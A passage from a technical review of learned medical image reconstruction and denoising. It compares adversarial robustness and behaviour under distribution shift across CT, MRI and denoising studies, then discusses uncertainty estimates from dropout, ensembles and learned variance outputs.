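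Genzel and colleagues call the work of Antun and colleagues inspiring but have several objections. Antun and colleagues computed attacks only for the learned methods, so readers couldn't tell whether a classical method would have been more robust. They showed damaged images instead of measuring how error grew with the size of the perturbation, and they set no fixed limit on that size. The networks also seem to have been trained on noise-free data.

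### Low-dose CT

Gandikota and colleagues addressed most of these objections. They attacked the sinogram, fixed the size of the perturbation, and tested FBP and total variation under the same attack as four networks. All four networks had been trained on data with Poisson noise. The test images were 100 simulated low-dose chest scans. Each attack took 20 steps, and they kept the worst result from five random starts. The table gives the PSNR in dB after untargeted attacks, with ε as a percentage of the sinogram's intensity range. The last column is the largest ratio they found of output change to input change.

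| Method | No attack | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBP | 30.4 | 25.2 | 18.7 | 13.0 | 15 |
| Total variation | 31.6 | 25.2 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 17 |
| FBP + U-Net | 35.5 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 7.4 | 47 |
| iRadonMap (fully learned) | 33.9 | 18.0 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 44 |
| Learned gradient descent (unrolled) | 34.6 | 21.1 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 30 |
| Learned Primal-Dual (unrolled) | 35.7 | 9.5 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 143 |

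Every network is more accurate than both classical methods on clean data but less accurate at every level of attack. Learned Primal-Dual, the most accurate of the six on clean data, is by far the least stable. At 9.5 dB its typical pixel error is a third of the brightness range. No radiologist would mistake such an image for a good scan, so an untargeted attack of this strength measures instability more than it produces hallucinations.

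The 1% attack is small even compared with the scan's own noise. It changes the typical reading by about 1%. The clean reconstructions, projected back into sinograms, differ from the recorded data by about 1.5% of the range, and most of that difference is presumably noise.

Classical methods also become less stable with fewer views. In a version of the test with 200 projections, FBP's largest amplification rose from 15 to 30. iRadonMap also became the least stable network, so a stability ranking from one scan geometry may not hold for another.

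The universal attack used the same 100 scans to find one perturbation per method, then applied it to 100 new ones. At 1%, Learned Primal-Dual fell from 35.9 to 7.9 dB on the new scans and FBP from 30.5 to 23.3. On the original scans, the universal perturbations damaged all six methods more than the perturbations tailored to each scan. This would be impossible if both searches had found the true worst case, because a tailored attack can always use the universal perturbation. The tailored search probably fell short because it ran for only 20 steps, while the universal search ran for 500 rounds. The worst case is therefore more severe than the table shows, for the classical methods as well.

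Gandikota and colleagues also tested each method on the perturbations computed for the others. At the 2.5% perturbation level, perturbations computed for FBP reduced every network to about 16 dB. Perturbations computed for Learned Primal-Dual reduced that method to 3.4 dB but left the other five at 25 to 27 dB. Much of what harms FBP therefore also harms the networks, while Learned Primal-Dual is also highly vulnerable to perturbations that affect the other methods much less.

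The localized attacks changed the classifier's rating of the nodule in all 100 scans, for all six methods, at every attack level. Inside the nodule region, the 1% attack cut FBP from 31.5 to 22.3 dB, total variation from 31.8 to 22.7 dB and Learned Primal-Dual from 36.0 to 18.3 dB. Outside the region, FBP lost almost nothing and Learned Primal-Dual lost about 2 dB. Because of the mask, the typical change per reading was only about 0.2% of the range.

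Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to the scan itself, since the altered images fitted the measurements nearly as well as the clean ones. If the data allow both a benign-looking and a malignant-looking nodule, a tiny perturbation can switch any method's reconstruction from one to the other. They suggest using such attacks to show a doctor which different diagnoses the same scan would support. However, the success rate depends on a classifier's output, and they did not ask radiologists whether the altered nodules would have changed a diagnosis.

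### Attacks on denoising

A denoiser's output can change for trivial reasons. Adding the same small amount to every pixel makes the picture slightly brighter, which raises the error but creates no artifact. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, rule this out with an attack called ObsAtk. For a denoiser D and a noisy picture y, it solves

maximise ‖D(y + e) − x‖₂², subject to ‖e‖₂ ≤ ρ and mean(e) = 0.

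After each step, ObsAtk subtracts the mean from the perturbation e and then, if e is larger than ρ, shrinks it to size ρ. Shrinking keeps the mean at zero, and Yan and colleagues prove that these two operations give the closest perturbation with zero mean and size at most ρ.

The attack on DnCNN, a standard 20-layer denoising network, kept the total noise within the range the network had trained on. For a total of at most 15 grey levels out of 255, for example, it combined random noise of 8 levels with a perturbation of 7. On 68 greyscale photographs, DnCNN's output had a PSNR of 31.7 dB with purely random noise of 15 levels and 26.1 dB under attack. The input has a PSNR of 24.6 dB at that noise level, so DnCNN normally improved the picture by about 7 dB, but by at most 1.5 dB under attack. In one example, noise stayed on a roof and strange contours appeared in the sky. Uniform random noise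 did no more harm than Gaussian noise, which suggests that the direction of the perturbation mattered, not the shape of the noise distribution.

Adversarial training is the usual defence. The developers attack the network while they train it and include the results in the training. Yan and colleagues minimise, up to a constant factor,

‖D(y) − x‖₂² + α·‖D(y) − D(y + e)‖₂²,

where e is the perturbation that ObsAtk finds at that moment. The first term rewards accuracy on ordinary noise, and the second rewards giving the same output with and without the attack. The balance α matters because a denoiser that returned the same grey picture every time would satisfy the second term perfectly.

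This training raised the result under attack from 26.1 to 27.3 dB but lowered the result on random noise by 0.3 dB. The attack still reduced the result by 4.0 dB, compared with 5.6 dB before. The training helped much more on real smartphone photographs, whose noise differs from the Gaussian noise used in training. It raised the score on them from 27.2 to 33.4 dB, almost equal to the 33.5 dB of a network trained on real noisy photographs.

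*Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares types of denoiser using a similar attack, denoising-PGD. The attack changed each pixel by at most about 3 grey levels, on pictures with noise of 25 levels. DnCNN trained for that one noise level lost 0.8 dB on average over 12 test pictures. DnCNN-B, which handles a range of unknown noise levels, lost 4.0 dB, and its output kept visible traces of noise. This is possibly because DnCNN-B must judge from the picture how much noise to remove, and an attack can corrupt that judgment too.

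Perturbations computed for DnCNN also degraded the output of denoisers with quite different designs, by 0.7 to 0.9 dB on average. To find out why, Ning and colleagues perturbed each of 12 noisy pictures by equal amounts in 100 directions around a circle. Roughly the same third of the circle, from 30 to 150 degrees, was harmful for every picture and every network they tried. Mixtures of two harmful pictures were also harmful. The harmful perturbations therefore seem to form a continuous region that many denoisers share. However, perturbations computed for DnCNN-B hardly affected denoisers that are given the noise level.

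Two of the more encouraging results should be read with some caution. BM3D, a classical denoiser that groups similar patches of a picture, lost only 0.06 and 0.22 dB on two attacked pictures. But the perturbations were computed for DnCNN, and no attack in that study targeted BM3D itself. Adversarial training cut DnCNN's average loss from 0.8 to 0.1 dB, apparently without worsening its performance on ordinary noise. However, the test perturbations came from DnCNN and DnCNN-B, and a new attack on the retrained network might well have done more damage.

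### Drawing a chosen line into an MRI scan

The attacks on CT and denoising mostly cause general damage or alter an existing nodule. The clearest evidence on inserting a chosen structure comes from MRI. In February 2026, Buğday, Saeys and Peck tried to make two pretrained networks, a U-Net and the unrolled network E2E-VarNet, add a short white line to the middle of knee and brain images. They allowed 150 steps for the perturbation search.

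The perturbation was invisible in the input. Basic reconstructions of the clean and attacked data, made without a network, matched to 50 dB or better on average. The networks' outputs from the same data matched much less closely, with averages from 26 dB (U-Net, brain) to 42 dB (E2E-VarNet, brain). The damage often spread well beyond the line. Some brain images gained what looked like extra folds, and in some knee images the shape of the joint changed.

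It is less clear how precisely the attack hit its target. Buğday and colleagues take the tiny final value of their objective, usually 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success, but that value depends on the scale of the pixel values. A perfect attack would also change nothing outside the mask, so the tiny value is hard to reconcile with the damage that spread beyond it.

They then tried to detect the attacks. A hospital has no clean version to compare with, so they reconstructed the same data with total variation and measured how much the network's image differed from the total-variation image, using PSNR, normalised error and SSIM. If hallucinations made the two images differ more, a simple threshold would detect them. The values for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely for all three scores, except for SSIM with the U-Net on brain images, where the overlap was smaller but still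 too large for a reliable test.

This isn't very surprising, because a network's image and a total-variation image differ in texture everywhere, and a short line adds little to a score averaged over the whole picture. The experiment rules out these scores, used this way, but it didn't test any pixel-by-pixel map. Buğday and colleagues also chose not to train a network as a detector, because they expected attackers to include the detector in their objective, as has happened repeatedly in image classification.

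### Are networks less stable than classical methods?

Genzel and colleagues trained more than 25 networks and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Antun and colleagues. They also attacked total variation, which required tracing the effect of each reading through the whole iterative algorithm. In every scenario, they found standard networks that were at least as robust as total variation.

Their CT test used simulated images of overlapping ellipses and 60 views. With a perturbation of 1% of the sinogram's total size, the U-Net's image had almost no visible errors. At 2% it contained false ellipses, but these were already in the FBP image given to the network. This is weak evidence for CT because the test required so much computation that they reported only individual images. They reported averages only for MRI and simpler test problems. On real knee MRI data, the networks had lower errors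 than total variation at every plotted attack level.

Buğday and colleagues, whose own results suggest the opposite, say the field hasn't reached a consensus. They cite a 2021 study by Darestani and colleagues, who found that both networks and classical methods are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. Several differences between the experiments help explain the disagreement.

**Noise in training.** Genzel and colleagues added fresh random noise to the training data in every pass, varying its strength from zero to a set maximum. Without this added noise, an unrolled network's error rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise in a test with handwritten digits, and in CT the U-Net amplified barely visible distortions at 1%. They compare training on noiseless data to the "inverse crime" of testing a method on unrealistically perfect simulations. A similar problem can arise with real scans,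 because developers often reconstruct the reference image from a full scan and then delete part of the same scan to make the input. Both then contain the same noise, so the network never learns to ignore it. Buğday and colleagues' pretrained networks may have had this weakness, since MRI training data is commonly prepared this way. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) trains CT networks with noise added to the sinogram before FBP, so the training images contain noise as it appears after FBP.

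Noise in training can't be the whole explanation, though. Gandikota and colleagues' networks were trained with Poisson noise, and Yan and colleagues' DnCNN with Gaussian noise of many strengths, but all were still easy to attack.

The percentages used for attack strength in the two CT studies aren't comparable. Gandikota and colleagues' 1% is a share of the intensity range and applies to every reading, while Genzel and colleagues' 1% is a share of the size of the whole sinogram. If the typical reading is a third of the range, changing every reading by 1% of the range amounts to 3% of the sinogram's size, which is more than the 2% that already produced false ellipses. Gandikota and colleagues also attacked noisy data, while Genzel and colleagues started from noiseless data. A stronger attack would explain why the networks did worse in absolute terms, but not why they did worse than FBP and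 total variation, which faced the same limit.

The studies also treated total variation differently, which favours Genzel and colleagues' conclusion. Genzel and colleagues tuned its settings to each noise level, and the networks still performed comparably. Gandikota and colleagues used one fixed setting, and total variation was still more robust than the networks.

"Unrolled" is evidently too broad a category to predict a network's stability. Genzel and colleagues found that using the measured data in every round made their unrolled network more accurate and more robust. Learned Primal-Dual, which is also unrolled, uses the data in every round too, but it was the least stable method in Gandikota and colleagues' test. Each round of Genzel and colleagues' network ends with a plain correction towards the measured data, whereas Learned Primal-Dual ends with a trained component and also processes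 the sinogram with trained components. Learned gradient descent, a simpler unrolled design, was the most stable of the networks Gandikota and colleagues tested.

Genzel and colleagues perturbed MRI data to cause errors in their unrolled network's reconstructions. Total variation produced the same false ellipses from that data as the network did. This supports their inference that the attack had put real ellipse-like features into the data, which any method would reproduce. The same defence does not work for Learned Primal-Dual, because the perturbations that ruined its images had comparatively little effect on total variation reconstructions.

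Both CT studies measure error over the whole image, so the choice of measure doesn't explain their different rankings, but it does affect what "equally robust" means. In the MRI tests, large perturbations made total variation blur fine details, like an oil painting, while the networks' images stayed sharp but gained tiny vessel-like structures in the fat around the knee. The two kinds of image can have the same total error, but only the networks' contain something a doctor might mistake for anatomy. Genzel and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is insensitive to several kinds of visible distortion, and that even the winning networks in a public MRI competition missed some small, rare signs of disease.

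Robustness also depends on the images and the scan geometry. Genzel and colleagues found that total variation and a network were both less robust when the MRI scan skipped parallel lines of data than when it measured along spokes. For limited-angle CT, *Robustness of data-driven approaches in limited angle tomography* (2024) gives a mathematical argument that a learned method can stably recover more than FBP if, roughly, the available views capture a large enough share of each training image well. In its simulations, with 60 to 100 degrees missing, a network removed almost all the artifacts and restored some edges that the views had missed. It did poorly on several thin ellipses whose edges were mostly missing from the views.

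Some networks are much less stable than FBP, and neither high accuracy nor noise in training rules this out. But the experiments don't support a general rule that networks are less stable. Genzel and colleagues' results show that well-trained networks can be as stable as total variation, at least on MRI data and simple simulated images. Their CT result still needs to be repeated on realistic anatomy and averaged over many scans. The comparison may matter less for small features, because the localized attacks changed the nodule with every method.

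Genzel and colleagues also provide better evidence on ordinary noise than Buğday and colleagues. All the networks Genzel and colleagues tested were robust to random perturbations and did better than total variation at medium and high noise levels. Random noise did far less harm than adversarial noise of the same size, and the gap was similar for total variation and the networks. Buğday and colleagues computed every perturbation and never measured how often random noise of the same size produces a false structure, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone.

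## Artifacts from inputs unlike the training data

A network can also fail on an input that nobody has tampered with. An atypical artifact is an error that arises where the input contains a kind of content or noise that was not in the training data. Researchers usually discuss such inputs as "distribution shift", a term that conflates several different things.

The object itself may be unfamiliar, like a metal hip or a rare tumour. The network may keep the unfamiliar feature, erase it, distort it or replace it with something familiar. In *Trainable joint bilateral filters for enhanced prediction stability in low-dose CT*, Wagner, Thies and colleagues (2022) trained a denoiser on abdominal scans without metal implants and tested it on scans with them. Children are another example, and the review *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* warns against assuming that results from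 adults apply to them.

An input can also differ from the training data only in its noise. The network may then leave the noise in, turn it into false structure, or remove real detail along with the noise.

Finally, the measurement may change with a new scanner, a lower dose or a different set of angles. This alters the streaks and grain in the input image, so a network may correct for artifacts that are no longer there and miss new ones. Real scans can differ from the training data in all these ways at once, and many experiments also combine these changes, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the errors.

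### Card symbols and text in medical scans

The best-known test of unfamiliar objects comes from the 2020 study of six networks described earlier. In its preprint, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun, Renna and colleagues added small but clearly visible card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to images, simulated the scans and checked whether these details survived reconstruction. They also reconstructed the same data with a classical method based on sparsity to check that the scan itself hadn't lost the details.

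| Network | Scan | Training images | Inserted details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 views | Ellipses only | All lost |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% of the data | Brains | Badly blurred |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | Knees | Moderately degraded |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 25% (trained for 33%) | Hearts | Kept |
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | Brains | Kept (a heart symbol) |

Physics World counted only one network that kept the details, whereas the preprint names two.

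The sixth network, Med 50, has the same design as Ell 50 but was trained on medical CT images. It would have been the natural control for testing whether training on ellipses caused the problem, but the main paper doesn't report how it handled inserted details.

Deep MRI was not trained on images containing spades or letters. It may have preserved them in its reconstructions because convolutional networks work largely with local patterns, and the edge of a spade looks much like any other edge. An image can therefore differ greatly from the training images as a whole but still be made up of familiar local patterns.

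### An early challenge from MRI

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, tested four MRI reconstruction methods on unfamiliar inputs: two trained networks, a classical sparsity method and an untrained network fitted to each scan separately. They moved from one knee collection to another with thinner slices, from knees to brains and back, and from average knee images to 100 especially difficult ones. The trained networks lost about as much accuracy as the other methods each time, and the best method usually stayed the best. Even the untrained methods had settings that the researchers had tuned on the original images.

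On some brain images, the networks trained on knee images left false patterns from the missing data, while the untrained network was more stable. This difference was not reflected in the scores. VarNet, the more advanced network, also needed a manual correction for the new dataset's resolution to make the comparison fair.

The study also tested small features by sliding a bright 3 × 3 pixel square across an image. Each method had its own weak regions, and VarNet and the classical method did worst in dark areas. On 22 knee images with real, annotated abnormalities, VarNet had the lowest error in the abnormal region and the classical method the highest, the same order as for overall quality. This is encouraging, but 22 images are too few to establish how the methods perform on rare disease.

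### Recent tests on CT

Newer CT experiments are less reassuring, particularly for large generative models. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) compares reconstructions of walnuts from 128 views by methods trained on walnuts, human organs, random ellipses or celebrity faces. PnP-Flow, a close relative of diffusion models, reached 33.1 dB when trained on walnuts, against about 28.5 dB for total variation. When trained on any of the other sets, it fell below total variation, as did two diffusion methods, DPS and RED-diff. DPS was slightly worse than total variation even when trained on walnuts.

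A learned regularizer with about 10,000 parameters beat total variation in PSNR whatever its training set. The diffusion models had about 80 million parameters, and Denker and colleagues suspect that large models reproduce their training images too closely. Training on similar subject matter did not ensure good results. The diffusion method DiffPIR failed after training on organ CT but beat total variation after training on faces, perhaps because the faces are more varied.

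Where the data did not fully determine the image, the learned regularizers tended to blur it, while the generative models produced realistic structures. Denker and colleagues consider these structures more harmful than the blurring.

In *MORE*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained four networks on Mayo Clinic scans of the chest, abdomen and head, and the same four on their own collection of scans from nine body regions. They tested both versions on scans of fractured feet. With 60 views, the Mayo-trained versions scored 1.8 to 6.7 dB lower than the others. RED-CNN, which cleans up a finished CT image, scored 26.8 dB instead of 32.5. But all the scans in their collection came from one hospital and one scanner model, so the test scans differed from the Mayo scans in scanner as well as anatomy.

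In the reverse test, on Mayo abdomen scans, training on the new collection surprisingly gave a higher PSNR than training on Mayo data in 15 of 16 comparisons. The new collection is larger and more varied, which evidently outweighed its mismatch with the test scans.

Scores on different test sets aren't directly comparable, because some images are harder for every method. *Cross-Distribution Diffusion Priors-Driven Iterative Reconstruction for Sparse-View CT* (2025) includes a classical method, ASD-POCS, which makes it possible to allow for this. Here are its PSNR values in dB:

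| Method | COCA (familiar heart scans) | Mayo scans | XCAT (computer-generated bodies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD-POCS (classical) | 28.3 | 26.3 | 31.6 |
| RED-CNN | 33.0 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| Restormer | 32.8 | 28.7 | 31.1 |

RED-CNN's lead over the classical method shrinks from 4.7 dB on familiar scans to 2.8 and 1.7 dB on unfamiliar ones. RED-CNN seems to do best on the unfamiliar XCAT images, but the classical method also does well on them, and Restormer's lead over it disappears there.

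*Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (Abo Oraig, 2026) tests a method that alternates corrections towards the measured data with a small trained denoiser. With a denoiser trained on handwritten digits, the method was about 3.4 dB better than total variation on digits at moderate noise, but 3.1 dB worse on pictures of clothing. With a denoiser trained on clothing, it was 2.2 dB better on those pictures, so the mismatch caused the poor result, not the method itself. Under mismatch, the reconstructions contained 0.43 false lesion-like blobs per image, compared with 0.03 for total variation.

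Abo Oraig also inserted lesions. On digits, the learned method made lesions harder to detect than total variation did, despite having a higher PSNR. On real chest CT, the learned method made them easier to detect than total variation did in all nine combinations of dose and views, significantly in six, although the two methods had about the same PSNR. It was never significantly better than smoothed FBP. These results concern one small denoiser, and Abo Oraig chose the CT analysis after seeing results, but they are a good reason not to use PSNR to judge whether a lesion remains detectable.

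### Unfamiliar noise

Denoising allows a cleaner test because a researcher can change the noise while keeping the pictures the same. In *Noise2Noise Revisited*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs with artificial Gaussian noise and applied them to real smartphone pictures. These networks improved the noisy pictures by only 0.8 to 3.7 dB, while networks of the same design trained on real smartphone noise improved them by 9.4 to 11.0 dB.

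In a control experiment that matched the picture content, Shang and colleagues attributed about 3 dB of the roughly 8 dB gap to the noise and about 5 dB to the scenes.

Unfamiliar noise doesn't always cause failure. On pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 10% of the values randomly black or white, the Gaussian-trained networks raised the PSNR from 15.1 to about 26 dB, while the classical denoiser BM3D reached 17.6 dB. Macdonald and colleagues use this noise and an image of a dove as atypical inputs in their detection tests. However, one network trained on smartphone noise lowered the PSNR of pictures with heavy speckle from 11.8 to 7.2 dB.

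One possible remedy is to limit what a network can do. In *IDF*, Kim, Ko and colleagues (2025) built a denoiser that computes each output pixel as a weighted average of nearby pixels, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. A single pass therefore can't make a pixel brighter than its brightest neighbour. After training on one level of Gaussian noise, the denoiser outperformed conventional networks on several other noise types. The constraint prevents some false details, but a chance cluster of bright noise could still remain after averaging.

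### A changed dose, scanner or number of views

A trained network may produce a worse image when a scan contains more data than the scans it was trained on. When Antun and colleagues increased the number of views beyond the number used in training, the images from Ell 50 and Med 50 got worse. Both networks had learned to remove the streaks of a 50-view scan. With more views the streaks are weaker and finer, and the networks probably corrected for streaks that weren't there. DAGAN also got worse with more data, and MRI-VN stopped improving. Only Deep MRI kept improving. AUTOMAP can't accept a different amount of data.

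Changing the dose mostly changes the noise, while changing the manufacturer can change the geometry, X-ray spectrum and reconstruction filter together. *Efficient Noise Context-Aware Representation for Low-Dose CT Denoising* (2026) reports visible artifacts when denoisers trained for Siemens scanner geometry process scans from GE machines. The diffusion-based denoiser CoreDiff also left artifacts at doses below its training range. *Noise-Inspired Diffusion Model for Generalizable Low-Dose CT Reconstruction* (2025) gives the non-Gaussian noise in CT images as one reason why diffusion models may produce unrealistic structures in these cases.

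Some new methods handle these changes better, according to the papers that introduce them. *Dose-Aware Cold Diffusion with Physics Consistency for Generalizable Low-Dose CT Reconstruction* (2026) reports 37.8 dB on chest scans at 10% of the normal dose, a level absent from training. *GenDiff* (2026) tests a network, without retraining, on an artificial body at 50% dose and on piglets at 10%, and finds it more accurate than other diffusion methods. The piglet test changes both the anatomy and the noise.

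### A rare tumour, correctly reconstructed

Suppose a network perfectly reconstructs a tumour of a type absent from its training data. A novelty detector should flag the scan, but an error detector should not, so no single score can be used to detect both novelty and error.

A simple model shows why the most unusual inputs do not always produce the largest errors. For one measured component of an image, c is the variance among normal images, n is the variance of the measurement noise, and r = c/n. If the component and the noise both follow Gaussian distributions, the best estimate for normal images combines the measurement with the normal average. Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* that this estimate keeps only a fraction r/(1 + r) of any departure from normal.

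Suppose a lesion changes a component by 12 units, where c = 9 and n = 1. Its reading lies about 3.8 standard deviations from normal on average, and the estimate keeps 90% of the change, leaving an error of 1.2 units. A second lesion changes a component by 3 units, where c = n = 1. Its reading lies only 2.1 standard deviations from normal on average, but the estimate keeps half of the change, leaving an error of 1.5 units. The more atypical lesion has the smaller error because the scanner measured its component more precisely relative to normal variation.

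Tricard and colleagues found that generative models trained on normal images preserved lesions well in some tests and poorly in others. In simulated 64-view CT, two models recovered only 61–62% of the contrast of inserted lesions, and four others recovered 72–85%. In simulated MRI with real brain tumours, the models kept 89–93% of the tumour contrast at the normal noise level. With eight times the noise, four of them kept only 72–84%.

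A tumour could go undetected even when the reconstruction preserved it. Tricard and colleagues subtracted an estimated healthy version of each brain from the reconstruction and divided the difference by its estimated uncertainty. With thresholds set on healthy scans, average sensitivity to the tumours was only 20.2%. In one example, the tumour was clearly visible in the average reconstruction, but its score stayed below the threshold. When they fixed the well-measured components to their measured values and accounted for the noise in those values, sensitivity rose to 44.1% with almost the same false-alarm rate.

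An image can also be flagged as unfamiliar when the network has reconstructed it better than FBP would. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) trained a network on the handwritten digit 0 and reconstructed digits from several random sets of angles. The reconstructions varied more for unfamiliar digits, so the variation worked as a novelty signal. But the network still improved on FBP for those digits, so replacing every flagged image with FBP would have made the results worse.

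Some disease detectors depend on poor reconstruction. They use a network trained on healthy brains, which should reproduce disease poorly, and compare its output with its input to find the disease. This approach fails if the network reproduces a tumour faithfully, as a reconstruction network should. The review *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that as little as 3% diseased images in the training data can significantly degrade such detectors.

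The difference between detecting errors and detecting novelty matters in medicine because the patients who most need an accurate scan are often atypical. Wu and colleagues note that public CT collections concentrate on the chest and mostly cover nodules, tumours and infections, leaving out rarer conditions. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, 50 contain a rare tumour. A network shows 45 of these tumours correctly and replaces the other five with healthy-looking tissue. If there are no other errors, a perfect error alarm flags five scans. A perfect novelty alarm that uses the measurements flags up to 50, and most of those images are correct.

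A novelty alarm that checks only the finished images is worse, because it flags the 45 correct images, where the tumour is visible, and passes the five where it has vanished. A doctor who took each flag to mean "this structure may be false" would distrust 45 real tumours and get no warning about the five missing ones. The flags could still be a useful prompt for a closer look or another scan.

### Atypical and adversarial inputs

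Atypical inputs arise in ordinary clinical use, such as when a patient has an implant or a hospital buys a new scanner. An attacker has to compute an adversarial input for a particular network and keeps the change small, whereas atypical features can be large and obvious. Atypical inputs are also far more likely, because hospitals routinely encounter unfamiliar patients and equipment, while random noise is very unlikely to match a computed perturbation.

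A network should reproduce an unfamiliar lesion, because it is really there, but ignore an adversarial perturbation, because the object hasn't changed. Making a network less sensitive to small changes in the data helps it resist adversarial perturbations but may hide a faint lesion. Antun and colleagues found that networks that did very well at one of these tasks tended to do very badly at the other. For example, Deep MRI kept every card symbol, but a perturbation too small to see put false structures in its images.

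## Uncertainty scores computed from the network itself

Because a network sometimes fails, many researchers compute an uncertainty map alongside its output image. The methods below need only the input image and the network, or several versions of it. None of them checks the output image against the measurements.

In this section, z is the network's input, which is the FBP image in CT and the noisy image in denoising, and Φ(z) is the network's output.

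### Noise in the data and gaps in the training

A pixel can be wrong because the input data don't determine its value, or because the training images didn't prepare the network for that input. The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training images reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Missing views cause aleatoric uncertainty, just as noise does. In the two-pixel example, if (2,0) and (0,2) are equally common, more training examples won't show which one is in the scanner. A second view would, so aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only when the measurements are fixed.

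Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, separate the two with the law of total variance. Let φ be a set of network weights that fits the training data, and x̂ a pixel's value in one output. Then

Var(x̂) = Var_φ[E(x̂ | φ)] + E_φ[Var(x̂ | φ)].

The epistemic part is the variance between the average outputs of different weight settings, and the aleatoric part is the average variance within a setting. Suppose a network produces the values 4 and 6 on two random runs with one weight setting, and 7 and 9 with another. The variance within each setting is 1, so the aleatoric part is 1. The settings' averages, 5 and 8, have a variance of 2.25, which is the epistemic part. The total is 3.25, which is also the variance of all four values.

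Nobody can try every weight setting that fits the training data, so practical methods estimate one or both parts of the uncertainty from a sample of settings. *Quantifying Sources of Uncertainty in Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (Barbano, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimates both parts for an unrolled network on sparse-view and limited-angle CT.

### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout began as a training technique. At each step it sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input T times with different random selections, and measures how much the outputs Φ₁(z), …, Φ_T(z) differ at each pixel:

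u(z)² = Σₜ (Φₜ(z) − average)² / (T − 1).

Outputs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 give a score u of 0.1. Macdonald and colleagues use the variance u² as the score, while *Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty* (Oala, Heiß and colleagues, 2021) uses u. Both scores rank the pixels in the same order, but their correlations with the error can differ.

The method requires T runs per image. Its inventors recommend at least 10, and Oala and colleagues use 128 for CT. A network that already contains dropout needs no further training.

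The dropout score reflects parts of the calculation that training left loosely determined. It reflects noise poorly, because all the thinned-out networks may predict the same average value. When Oala and colleagues added independent noise to simulated one-dimensional signals and their measurements, the dropout score failed to reflect it. The score's size also depends on the share of values that dropout removes, which the developer chooses. Macdonald and colleagues used 5% for their denoiser and 70% for their CT network.

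*Using Uncertainty in Deep Learning Reconstruction for Cone-Beam CT of the Brain* (2021) uses the dropout variance map to combine the network's image with a physics-based reconstruction. It treats high variance as a sign of something missing from the training data, such as an unfamiliar disease. This works only if the variance rises at unfamiliar structures, but Chan and colleagues found that dropout failed to highlight artificially inserted metal implants in a CT test.

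An ensemble replaces the random selections with separately trained networks. The developer trains M networks from different random starting weights, averages their outputs to get the image, and computes the score with the same variance formula. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, but may disagree elsewhere because they started from different weights. *UncertaINR* (2022), which uses ensembles of dropout networks for CT, notes that the benefit of adding networks diminishes after about ten.

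Training takes the most time. On a lung CT dataset, Chan and colleagues needed 441 minutes to train an ensemble of ten diffusion models and 47 minutes to train one model with dropout, but the dropout model's images were less accurate, at 30.3 dB against 35.0 dB for the ensemble. Their method, which trains a second network to generate many sets of weights for one diffusion model, took 49 minutes and reached 35.2 dB. They run the diffusion model repeatedly with each set of weights and use the variation between those runs to estimate the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

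On its own, disagreement between ensemble members can badly understate the uncertainty when noise is the main problem. *PULSE* (Sizemore and Liang, 2026) points out that the members then tend to converge on similar predictions, so the intervals come out too narrow. It has each member output its own variance and adds the average of these variances to the variance between the members' images. The sum still doesn't account for errors that all the members share.

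### A network that outputs a mean and a variance

A variance output also works without an ensemble. In the method that Oala and colleagues call ProbOut, the network has two outputs for each pixel, a mean m and a variance v, and training minimises

(x − m)²/v + log v,

summed over pixels. A large v makes errors cheap but increases the logarithm. If the squared error at a certain kind of pixel averages s², the loss is smallest at v = s². Errors of about 0.02 therefore lead to a variance of 0.0004, and the score √v is 0.02. (The published formula takes the absolute value of log v. On images scaled from 0 to 1, that would push every variance up to 1, so the plain logarithm is presumably what the researchers used.)

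One run gives both outputs, and the larger last layer adds almost no computation. But ProbOut can't be added to a finished network without retraining, and the retrained network may produce worse images. In Oala and colleagues' limited-angle CT test, the retrained network's mean squared error was 0.0067, nine times that of the original. One possible reason is that the loss function lets training raise v at a difficult pixel instead of improving m. But when Sizemore and Liang added the same kind of output to a CT denoiser, PSNR hardly changed (35.45 dB, against 35.49 dB without it).

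Their variance map was nearly uniform. To keep training stable, they had stopped log v from falling below −7, which sets a minimum score of 0.03, or 42 Hounsfield units (HU) on their images. HU is the CT density scale on which air is −1000 and water is 0. Most errors were smaller than this minimum. The score was at the minimum for 99.7% of the pixels, and intervals meant to contain 90% of the true values contained 99.5%. Sizemore and Liang's dropout and ensemble baselines had the same minimum, which makes their comparison of the methods on CT hard to interpret.

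Their own proposal replaces the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which assigns no probability to values outside 0 to 1. The network outputs a mean μ and a concentration ν, and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(1 + ν). On the one test patient, the 90% intervals contained 90.3% of the true values in soft tissue and bone but only 71.2% over the whole image. The air around the patient probably explains the difference, because much of it has a true value of exactly 0 after clipping, and a central interval leaves out the low end of the distribution.

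A learned variance v responds well to noise and to places that were difficult in training, such as edges. But on an unfamiliar input, v is as much an extrapolation as the predicted mean m.

### Interval neural networks

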